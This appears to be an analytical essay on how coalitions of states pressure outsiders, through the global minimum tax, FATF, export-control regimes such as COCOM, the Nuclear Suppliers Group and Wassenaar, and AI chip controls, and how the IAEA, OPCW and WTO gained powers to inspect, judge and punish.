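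Suppose ten such companies use the haven, which collects 50 million from them in total. If it raises its rate to 15 per cent, companies that already owe the minimum because of other countries' rules will stay, and the rest will move to another haven. If those rules cover three of the companies, the haven would collect 45 million at the higher rate, so it keeps its low rate. If they cover four, it would collect 60 million, so it raises the rate. The haven has a tipping point, as the states facing a trade penalty did, and each country that adopts the scheme can move the haven closer to it.

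### The American exemption

The United States had been one of the scheme's strongest supporters, but President Trump withdrew American support on returning to office in January 2025. The administration objected most to the undertaxed profits rule, under which a foreign government could tax an American company's local subsidiary if the company had paid too little tax on profits it earned in the United States.

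Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that in May 2025 Congress considered a measure called section 899, which would have put extra taxes on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including the undertaxed profits rule. In June the other G7 governments agreed in principle to exempt US-based groups from both that rule and the income inclusion rule. Congress then dropped section 899 at the administration's request.

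More than 145 countries and territories accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports. Some had worried it would put their own companies at a disadvantage. Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their tax rules are strong enough, but in January only the United States had qualified.

American companies still have to pay domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate. They also owe the United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits, which is easier to satisfy because it averages across countries. A company that earns 100 million in a haven, taxed at 5 per cent, and 100 million elsewhere, taxed at 25 per cent, pays 15 per cent on average, so it may owe the United States no more tax. Pillar Two applies its 15 per cent minimum to each country separately, so it would add 10 million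 in tax on the haven profits.

The exemption reduces the pressure on havens without removing it. If five of the ten companies in the example are American, a haven that charges 15 per cent would still collect 75 million from the other five, even if every American company left. If seven are American, it would collect only 45 million and would do better with its old rate. Real havens seem closer to the first case. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains in tax revenue.

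Speck also asks whether governments will now compete through tax incentives instead. A haven could collect 15 million from a company with profits of 100 million and return 8 million as a credit or subsidy, so the company would pay 7 per cent. The January agreement gave governments more freedom to offer certain incentives, so this is a real danger to the minimum rate.

Sarson thinks the global minimum tax has survived for now because its main supporters stayed and the new rules leave other countries little room to demand exemptions (*Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*). The campaigners Milin and Georges consider the new arrangement flawed but better than abandoning the tax (*The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*).

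### Who pays, and who had a say

Members may drop trade penalties because they lose trade too, but they have little reason to drop these three kinds of pressure. A top-up tax brings in money for the government that collects it. The owner of a detained ship pays for the repairs and the lost time, and a bank closes a risky account to protect its own profits. Members may still back down if the outsider can hurt them in return. The United States could do that because foreign investors earn so much there, whereas Guernsey could not.

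Outsiders also need some kinds of access more than others. Few countries can do without international payments, so a bank's refusal to process them affects almost every part of an economy. A port ban affects only ships that want to trade in the region that imposes it. The minimum tax has a wide reach because it covers companies with a headquarters or subsidiary in any country that applies it, but it applies only to the biggest groups.

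Banks' decisions are the hardest for governments to control. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows came back after a country left the grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Morse says that Caribbean countries which once had four or five international banks may now have one, and that for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Much of the harm falls on people who had no part in money laundering, such as families who depend on money from relatives abroad. FATF is only partly responsible for the banks' withdrawal, because other banking rules also contributed.

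FATF also faces the strongest objection about fairness, because a small group writes standards for nearly every country. *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford to) Win* (2017) argues that rich countries imposed a failing approach on the rest of the world and that developing countries bear an especially heavy burden. FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey, but never a G7 country. Yet Morse notes that American trust and property laws have helped people hide money.

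FATF responded in part in October 2024 by giving priority to reviews of its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF 2024). It will normally not review the least developed countries unless it finds that they pose a significant risk. This should spare some of the poorest countries from review, but it does not give them a vote on the standards.

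Port inspections are easier to defend because shipowners choose to enter the port, and most of the standards come from the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency in which nearly every country with a coast can take part. A country that rejected a treaty may still dislike its ships having to comply with it, but it has little basis for demanding that another country admit them to its ports on any other terms.

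The tax scheme included far more governments in its decisions than FATF does, yet the United States agreed on its exemption with six other rich countries months before the full group approved it. According to RegFollower, critics say the deal favours powerful multinationals and costs other countries billions in revenue. They see more hope for tax reform at the United Nations, where every member state has one vote.

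## How supplier groups use control of scarce goods

A few states can put pressure on outsiders, even without large banks, ports or markets, if they make something others need. A supplier group is a coalition of states that together control the supply of a sensitive good and agree on rules for exporting it. It may need only two members, and a group of forty can be too large. Its power depends on its share of the supply and on how fast outsiders can find or build a replacement.

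### Two suppliers and one buyer

Suppose two of the ten states make an advanced machine, and access to it is worth 4 a year to a third state. The two suppliers will sell it only if the buyer restrains the harmful activity. As in the earlier examples, restraint alone would leave the buyer a net 3 a year worse off, so accepting the deal would leave it 1 a year better off.

The buyer could also refuse and build its own machine for a one-off cost of 10. Over ten years, accepting costs it 30, while refusing costs 10 plus 4 for each year it goes without a machine. Refusing therefore costs less if the buyer can build the machine in under five years. If building takes three years, refusing costs 22, so the buyer refuses, but if it takes eight, refusing costs 42, so the buyer accepts.

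A rival producer can make the threat of a cut-off ineffective. If a state outside the group could meet half the buyer's need, the buyer would lose only 2 a year from a cut-off. It would lose more by accepting restraint, so it would refuse even if it could never build the machine itself. If the group added five members that don't make the machine, these figures would stay the same.

Suppliers may also refuse to sell to a rival on any terms, to slow it down. The rival then gains nothing by changing its behaviour and has a stronger reason to build its own machine.

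### COCOM's embargo

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc aimed to slow a rival. Members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), founded in 1949, agreed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. The committee began work in January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France. It had 15 members by 1953 and 17 when it ended, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO.

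COCOM had no treaty, and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The members kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, and argued mainly about the industrial goods. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

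Every COCOM decision had to be unanimous. A member that wanted to sell a banned item needed the consent of all the others, so a single objection kept the ban in place. Of 1,087 requests for exceptions in 1977, COCOM rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. A single objection could also keep a new item off the list. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* said that the rule strengthened COCOM while its members agreed and gave each of them a veto when their interests diverged.

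At first the allies had a strong financial reason to comply with the export controls. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed in COCOM because none wanted to arm the Soviet Union, but they pressed for a shorter list of controlled goods. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. American companies made about half of the requests for exceptions, although their government was the strictest member.

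### Quieter submarines

In late 1983 and early 1984 the Soviet Union acquired several high-precision milling machines from Japan's Toshiba Machine, with computer controls supplied by Norway's Kongsberg. Soviet factories used the machines to mass-produce quieter ship propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder to track, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

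Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). Once one supplier sells, the others lose business by refusing, without keeping the good from the buyer, so they become more likely to sell too. In 1988 the US Congress responded with a law that barred companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

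Diversion was more common than direct illegal sales. A company in a country outside COCOM would buy a machine legally and ship it on to a banned destination. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union could also legally buy personal computers from new producers in Taiwan and South Korea, and in 1990 COCOM lifted its controls on most personal computers. COCOM had tried to recruit such countries as partners, but the National Academies found that COCOM as a whole offered them no economic benefit for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing.

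### What the embargo achieved

In 1978 a former head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of 2 to 5 years. The Pentagon later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet buying and theft had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Even so, the National Academies judged in 1990 that the Soviet Union was at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies.

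Marks (2023) argues in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that export controls played a critical role in the West's Cold War victory, but that they worked better because the Soviet and Chinese economies traded little with the West. A Hoover Institution paper reports that most analysts attribute the Soviet lag to failures inside the Soviet system. Lind and Mastanduno agree, citing managers at a Soviet chemical plant who made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell workers to use both hands and turn the valve anticlockwise three times.

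The Soviet Union obtained much Western technology and still fell behind, so its economy probably held it back more than COCOM's embargo did. The embargo is therefore weak evidence that similar controls would hold back a country that is good at using the technology it acquires.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975, seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for sales. France, a major exporter, had not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but an agreement among suppliers could still bind it, at least politically.

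The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises and to states that open all their nuclear sites to international inspection. India refused this condition because it had a weapons programme. It developed its own reactors from the Canadian design and tested weapons again in 1998.

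India never fully replaced the nuclear imports it had lost. It had little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of fuel. The United States, which wanted closer ties with India, asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its export rules. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had reservations, but they gave way in September 2008, and the group approved the exemption by consensus.

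The shortage had given suppliers some leverage, which they used to get inspections of India's civilian reactors. But they gave up most of their hold over India without limiting its weapons, and showed other governments that a large enough country could wait out the rules.

In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China, a member since 2004, blocked the application, arguing that members should belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An exemption from the group's rules already let India buy nuclear goods, but membership would have given it a vote on future rules and a veto over the admission of its rival Pakistan. This helps explain why the group could agree to trade with India but not to admit it.

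### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

COCOM closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, its 17 members had begun negotiating a successor in November 1993. They brought in former adversaries, including Russia. The new group covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, and it names no target countries.

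| Group | Members | What members agree to do | What one member can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM (1949–1994) | 7, later 17 | Withhold listed goods from communist states | Changes to the lists, and individual sales |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1975) | 7, now 48 | Sell nuclear goods only on agreed conditions | New rules, exemptions and new members |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | 33, now 42 | Keep a common control list and exchange information | Changes to the list, and new members |

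A veto does more harm in the Wassenaar Arrangement than it did in COCOM. A COCOM member could veto a sale, which kept the embargo strict. In Wassenaar, each government decides on its own exports, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that nobody can veto a proposed sale. An objection can only block changes to the list or the membership, and an unchanged list gradually becomes less useful as technology advances.

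Russia has blocked several major additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It has also held up Montenegro's admission, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Members still agreed on smaller changes in December 2025, updating entries on lasers and parachutes and removing some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

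Russia has blocked new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so other members have adopted their own. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's export control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Governments had worked out many of the technical details in Wassenaar meetings, so the group is still useful for discussing controls, even when it cannot adopt them.

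China applied to join in the 2000s, but members doubted its record on sensitive exports and the application stalled. SIPRI suggests that members reconsider it, since China is now a major supplier that sets its own rules. Admitting China might bring its controls closer to those of other members, but it would also give one more state a veto.

### Five states that make AI chips possible

Production of the most advanced AI chips is much more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each sensitive nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The leading companies are in five places:

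| Place | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, above all Nvidia's, plus design software and manufacturing equipment |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips, by TSMC |
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and have no rival |
| Japan | Manufacturing equipment and specialised materials |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly |

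The five have no joint body like COCOM, although Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, deals with AI supply chains more broadly. The United States has written most of the rules itself and pressed the others to match them. It also claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including much of what the other four produce. The United States can therefore act without consensus, but its allies have less say in rules that cost their companies sales.

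In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment to make them. In October 2023 it tightened the limits and required licences for exports to 43 more countries, because Chinese companies were buying through subsidiaries and middlemen. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of manufacturing equipment. Lind and Mastanduno see the controls growing as they did in the Cold War. Officials promised to guard only a few vital technologies, but each loophole and political crisis gave them a reason to add more. A longer list is harder to enforce and harder for allies to accept.

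### Chips that China can rent

Controls on shipments stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but a company could still rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. The White House has said that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

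The Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together towards the limit, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

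Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to a US-based company that reports its purchases each month. The rule formally ends a January 2025 plan that was never enforced, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world but let 18 allies buy without limit.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Financial Times report that smugglers moved $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the first months of the second Trump administration. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes allegations that middlemen sent China $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. In one case, according to a US indictment, smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, so that inspectors would not notice the real ones were gone (Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules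 to curb Chinas access* (2026)). Some of these claims are untested in court, and successful smuggling leaves no record, so the true total could be well above or below the reported sums.

### Whether controls use up their own leverage

Critics argue that the target of a ban learns to do without the banned goods. Just as the ozone treaty created a market for CFC substitutes, chip controls may create one for Chinese chips, because companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Nvidia argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026), but it also stood to lose sales under those limits.

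Lind and Mastanduno add that China is far better than the Soviet Union was at absorbing foreign technology. Without ASML's best machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older ones to make chips one generation behind TSMC's, although a smaller share of them worked. Huawei was building a research centre in Shanghai to develop its own chipmaking machines.

Supporters reply that substitution has been slow for the goods that matter most. In 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. SMIC's progress makes that look too confident, but in November 2026, with the new rule approaching, Chinese AI companies were still rushing to reserve capacity in foreign data centres. They would hardly have done so if they could get enough good chips at home. Belfield also points out that buyers cannot get around a ban for long by stockpiling, because each generation of chips is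 soon out of date. An AI company must keep buying thousands of new chips, whereas a few milling machines served Soviet shipyards for years.

China had also been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, so it would have sought independence in any case. The important question is how much the controls speed this up. Nobody has reliable estimates, but suppose China would need twelve years to match foreign chips if it could buy them freely, and eight if it could not. A ban would keep the best chips from China for eight years, but the suppliers would lose four years in which they could have used access as a bargaining tool. The ban would therefore suit a government that expects the greatest danger from AI within eight years, but not one that hopes to negotiate limits in the decade after.

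As a compromise, the United States has allowed limited sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and in November 2026 President Trump suggested that newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the best (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Such sales keep Chinese companies partly dependent on Nvidia but also give them computing power they would otherwise lack.

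A supplier group's leverage also depends on how well its members could do without what the target sells them. China, for example, can withhold rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons makers need. In 2025 the United States reversed a ban on another Nvidia chip, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. When it extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies that September, China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved their measures.

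### From export controls to a treaty

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give the controls a different purpose. It is modeled on an NPT article that bars parties from exporting nuclear materials to states without international safeguards. Parties to the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state unless an international AI agency had found that the state regulates frontier AI safely. The controls would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips.

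The suppliers could build up to this in four steps:

1. They give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies.
2. They make each holder responsible for passing chips on lawfully, and check a random sample.
3. They require security features in the chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
4. They withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency's safety system.

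The agreement would, at least in principle, let China gain access by making its AI safer, which today's controls do not allow. China would then be like the buyer in the earlier example, who accepts a condition if meeting it is less of a burden than building a replacement. But Belfield expects that the AI agency would probably begin without China, in which case the agreement would at first put pressure mainly on other importers. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which might resent it, much as many states resent the NPT for allowing only some states to have nuclear weapons.

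The harder problem is that a government accepting inspections in return for chips must trust that the supply will continue as long as it complies. The United States has traded chip controls for minerals and loosened or tightened them as relations with China changed, so a US promise of continued supply is hard to believe. A treaty could help if it took decisions about supply away from any one supplier, but the United States would then have to let an international agency's findings guide its exports.

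The agreement would also need a rule for updating its list of chips, which would be out of date within a year or two. If every party had a veto, updates could stall, as they have under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The ozone treaty's parties can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds majority. In the nuclear system, about 190 states belong to the NPT, while the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group set the conditions for exports. A chip agreement with a similar division could admit any number of buyers without giving each a veto over the list, though the five suppliers would still have to agree with one another.

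## How treaty bodies gain power to inspect, judge and punish

Belfield's chip agreement would depend on an international agency that could examine how a state regulates AI and find its rules unsafe. Governments seldom give an agency that much power at the start. The treaty bodies for nuclear material, chemical weapons and trade gained their powers in stages, usually after an event exposed a gap in the old rules.

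| Body | Event | Legal change | New power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspectorate | The NPT enters into force, 1970 | Parties without nuclear weapons accept checks on all their nuclear material | Inspect every declared site |
| Nuclear inspectorate | Discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | Look for undeclared work |
| Chemical inspectorate | Gas attacks in Syria, and Russian vetoes at the UN | Majority decision of the parties, 2018 | Name the attackers |
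| Chemical inspectorate | Findings that Syria's air force used gas | Majority decision of the parties, 2021 | First use of the power to suspend a member's rights |
| Trade body | Blocked rulings, and American threats of unilateral sanctions | New dispute rules, 1995 | Binding rulings and authorised retaliation |

### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its checks, known as safeguards, combine bookkeeping, cameras, seals and inspections. Early safeguards covered individual facilities, often because the country that sold a reactor had made inspection a condition of the sale. A state could therefore have one reactor under inspection and run another uninspected.

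The NPT requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material. The state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration. If a plant reports 500 kilograms of uranium and inspectors find only 480, the operator has to explain the difference. States with little or no nuclear material can suspend most of these duties under a protocol introduced in 1971.

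In practice, inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA had not detected it earlier, although Iraq had a full-scope agreement. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, some of the work had taken place in buildings next to those under inspection.

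The IAEA began to make fuller use of powers it already had. It explains that other measures needed new legal authority, and its Board of Governors approved a model text for these, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium.

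More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

The IAEA later began to plan its work around each state as a whole rather than around individual facilities (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024). Under the older approach, two states with the same type of reactor got much the same inspections. The IAEA can now concentrate on the ways a particular state would be most likely to obtain material for a bomb.

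### Where a nuclear finding stops

An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the IAEA's director general, who passes it to the Board, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. The Board of 35 governments then votes on whether the state has broken its agreement. If it finds a violation, it must call on the state to correct it and report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance (Fisher, 2023), but that is a small loss for a government building its own weapons programme.

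Serious penalties therefore depend on the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. In 2011 the Board reported Syria, one of the six, over a building that had probably been a secret reactor, but the Council took no action.

Iran has been the longest test of this procedure. The Arms Control Association recounts that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions. A 2015 deal between Iran and major powers suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

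The deal also included a procedure, known as snapback, to get around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member's veto of that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025.

But snapback could not make unwilling governments carry out the sanctions. Russia calls the restored sanctions illegal. In September 2026, it and China vetoed a one-year extension for the UN experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). The experts had never started work, because the Council had not approved any of the proposed members.

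Meanwhile, the IAEA had lost access to Iran's most important sites. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the damaged ones. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China voted against reporting Iran.

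Iran's ambassador replied that attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The IAEA can no longer account for Iran's uranium. Before the attacks, it calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that, as of mid-November 2026, inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant.

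The Board does not need unanimity, so it was able to reach a finding on Iran despite three opposing votes. But it has no comparable means of reopening a site that a government has closed.

### Chemical inspectors who may name attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began in 1997 with stronger powers than the IAEA had at first. Its inspectors watched governments destroy their declared weapons, a task that ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. They also routinely visit chemical plants to check what companies have reported.

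The treaty provides for challenge inspections to address suspicions about undeclared sites. Any party can request one at any site in another party's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment.

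No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A government that did might have to reveal how it learned about the suspected site, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The accused government could also respond with a challenge of its own. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure how many.

The OPCW gained its next major power as a result of the war in Syria. Its investigators could establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015, a joint team with the United Nations took on the task of identifying those responsible, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. Russia also vetoed attempts to replace it, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. The OPCW's director-general called the result a "major gap".

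Britain and 30 other countries then took the matter to the treaty's parties, none of which has a veto. In June 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let the OPCW identify attackers in Syria, according to SIPRI. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so the proposal needed 71 votes.

A formal amendment to the treaty's main provisions fails if a single party votes against it, so supporters treated the new power as part of the OPCW's existing duties, which let a two-thirds majority approve it. Russia objected that this went beyond the treaty and took over the Security Council's role. The new investigators later found Syria's air force responsible for several attacks, including one with chlorine in the town of Saraqeb in February 2018.

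In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the OPCW. This was the first such suspension in the organisation's history, according to Quinn and Masterson (2021) in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Syria Direct explains that the parties cannot expel a member, but they can recommend that states take collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN.

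President Bashar al-Assad's government did not give up its remaining weapons after the suspension, and cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's voting rights, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The prospect of regaining those rights may have encouraged the new government to cooperate, but it also wanted better relations with the West. The suspension is weak evidence that losing voting rights changes a determined violator's behaviour.

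### From a loser's veto to binding trade rulings

Trade rules had the opposite problem, because governments could get an independent judgement but the loser could block it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 grew from 23 parties to 128 (McRae, 2021, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). Its panels heard complaints, but a panel's report became binding only if all the parties accepted it, including the government that had lost.

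This worked better than one might expect, and the parties adopted about 80 per cent of panel reports, according to Rubini (2021). Governments that lost one case might want to win the next, so they had reason to accept an unwelcome ruling. But the United States grew increasingly annoyed by blocked reports, and in the 1980s it threatened trade sanctions of its own. Other governments didn't want the United States to act as both judge and enforcer, which gave them a reason to accept a stronger court.

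The WTO, which replaced GATT's provisional arrangements in 1995, reversed the voting rule. Members adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus against it (Palmeter and Mavroidis 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*). Consensus requires that no member present object, so a ruling can be rejected only if the member that won the case agrees. A member also cannot refuse to take part in a case (WTO, *Solución de controversias*).

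The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets out what happens after a ruling:

1. The losing government gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
2. If it fails to comply, the two sides negotiate compensation, which is voluntary.
3. If they have not agreed within 20 days, the winner can ask permission to withdraw trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs.
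4. Members grant permission unless there is a consensus against it. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it.

The retaliation must equal the harm. If an unlawful tariff costs the complainant 100 million a year, the complainant may take back trade benefits worth up to that amount. The retaliation must stop once the offender complies.

The dispute over American steel tariffs in 2002–2003 followed a faster version of this procedure. The United States had presented the tariffs, which went up to 30 per cent, as emergency protection against a surge of imports. A separate WTO agreement lets exporters retaliate soon after a ruling that such tariffs are unlawful. The EU won the case together with seven other members and had tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods ready. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs under this threat. They had protected American steelmakers for about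 20 months, and the United States owed no compensation for that period.

The right to retaliate is much less useful to small countries. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators set its permitted retaliation at $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua's own consumers while barely affecting the United States. The arbitrators let Antigua target American intellectual property instead, but it still did not get the market access it had won.

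### An appeal body without judges

The 1995 reform still let any WTO government veto one important decision, the appointment of members to the Appellate Body, which is the WTO's standing court of appeal. The body was to have seven members, with three hearing each case. They served four-year terms, renewable once. Governments appointed them by ordinary consensus, so one objection could keep a seat empty.

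The United States used this power more often from 2016. It argued that the Appellate Body had created duties that governments had never accepted, missed its 90-day deadline and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. In December 2019 two more terms expired, leaving only one member.

A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, although nobody can hear the appeal. Under the dispute rules, members cannot adopt a panel report until the appeal is complete. Appealing therefore suspends the ruling indefinitely, which gives the losing side back much of the veto it had under GATT.

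Third World Network, an advocacy group, describes several responses that lawyers and governments proposed. Some argued that the United States was breaking its duty to help fill vacancies. Others suggested a separate dispute agreement without the United States, or arbitration in place of appeals.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on an existing rule that lets two members agree to be bound by an arbitrator. Participants promise in advance to send their appeals against one another to three arbitrators, drawn from a pool of ten. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025.

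The arrangement restores binding appeals between participants, and the usual rules on retaliation apply to the arbitrators' decisions. In the first case, in December 2022, the arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute with Colombia over frozen fries. But the arrangement does not apply to disputes with the United States or India, which have not joined.

Barrett's theory of holdouts would predict this kind of step. The other governments gained more by going ahead than by waiting for the United States. They could also keep the benefit to themselves, since a government gets the others' promise not to block rulings only if it makes the same promise.

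### How the bodies got around a veto

A scandal helped bring about each reform but was not enough by itself. Gas attacks in Syria continued for years before the OPCW could name those responsible, and the evidence against Syria over its suspected reactor led to no sanctions. The governments that wanted to change the OPCW also had a forum where a majority could decide. The many crises that changed nothing are easier to forget, so these examples don't show that crises usually strengthen institutions.

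Majority voting let the IAEA's Board and the OPCW's parties act over the objections of Russia and China. The WTO got a similar result by adopting rulings unless its members agree by consensus to reject them. Snapback and challenge inspections also go ahead unless enough governments act to stop them. This approach helps only if someone is willing to start the procedure, and no government has been willing to request a challenge inspection.

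A treaty body also needs money and staff that a single unhappy member cannot easily withhold. IAEA and OPCW members pay shares set by a formula, and inspectors may not take instructions from their home governments. The OPCW's new investigators needed funding in the 2019 budget, which the parties approved by 99 votes to 27. At the WTO, by contrast, the United States would accept the 2020 budget only if it limited spending on the Appellate Body.

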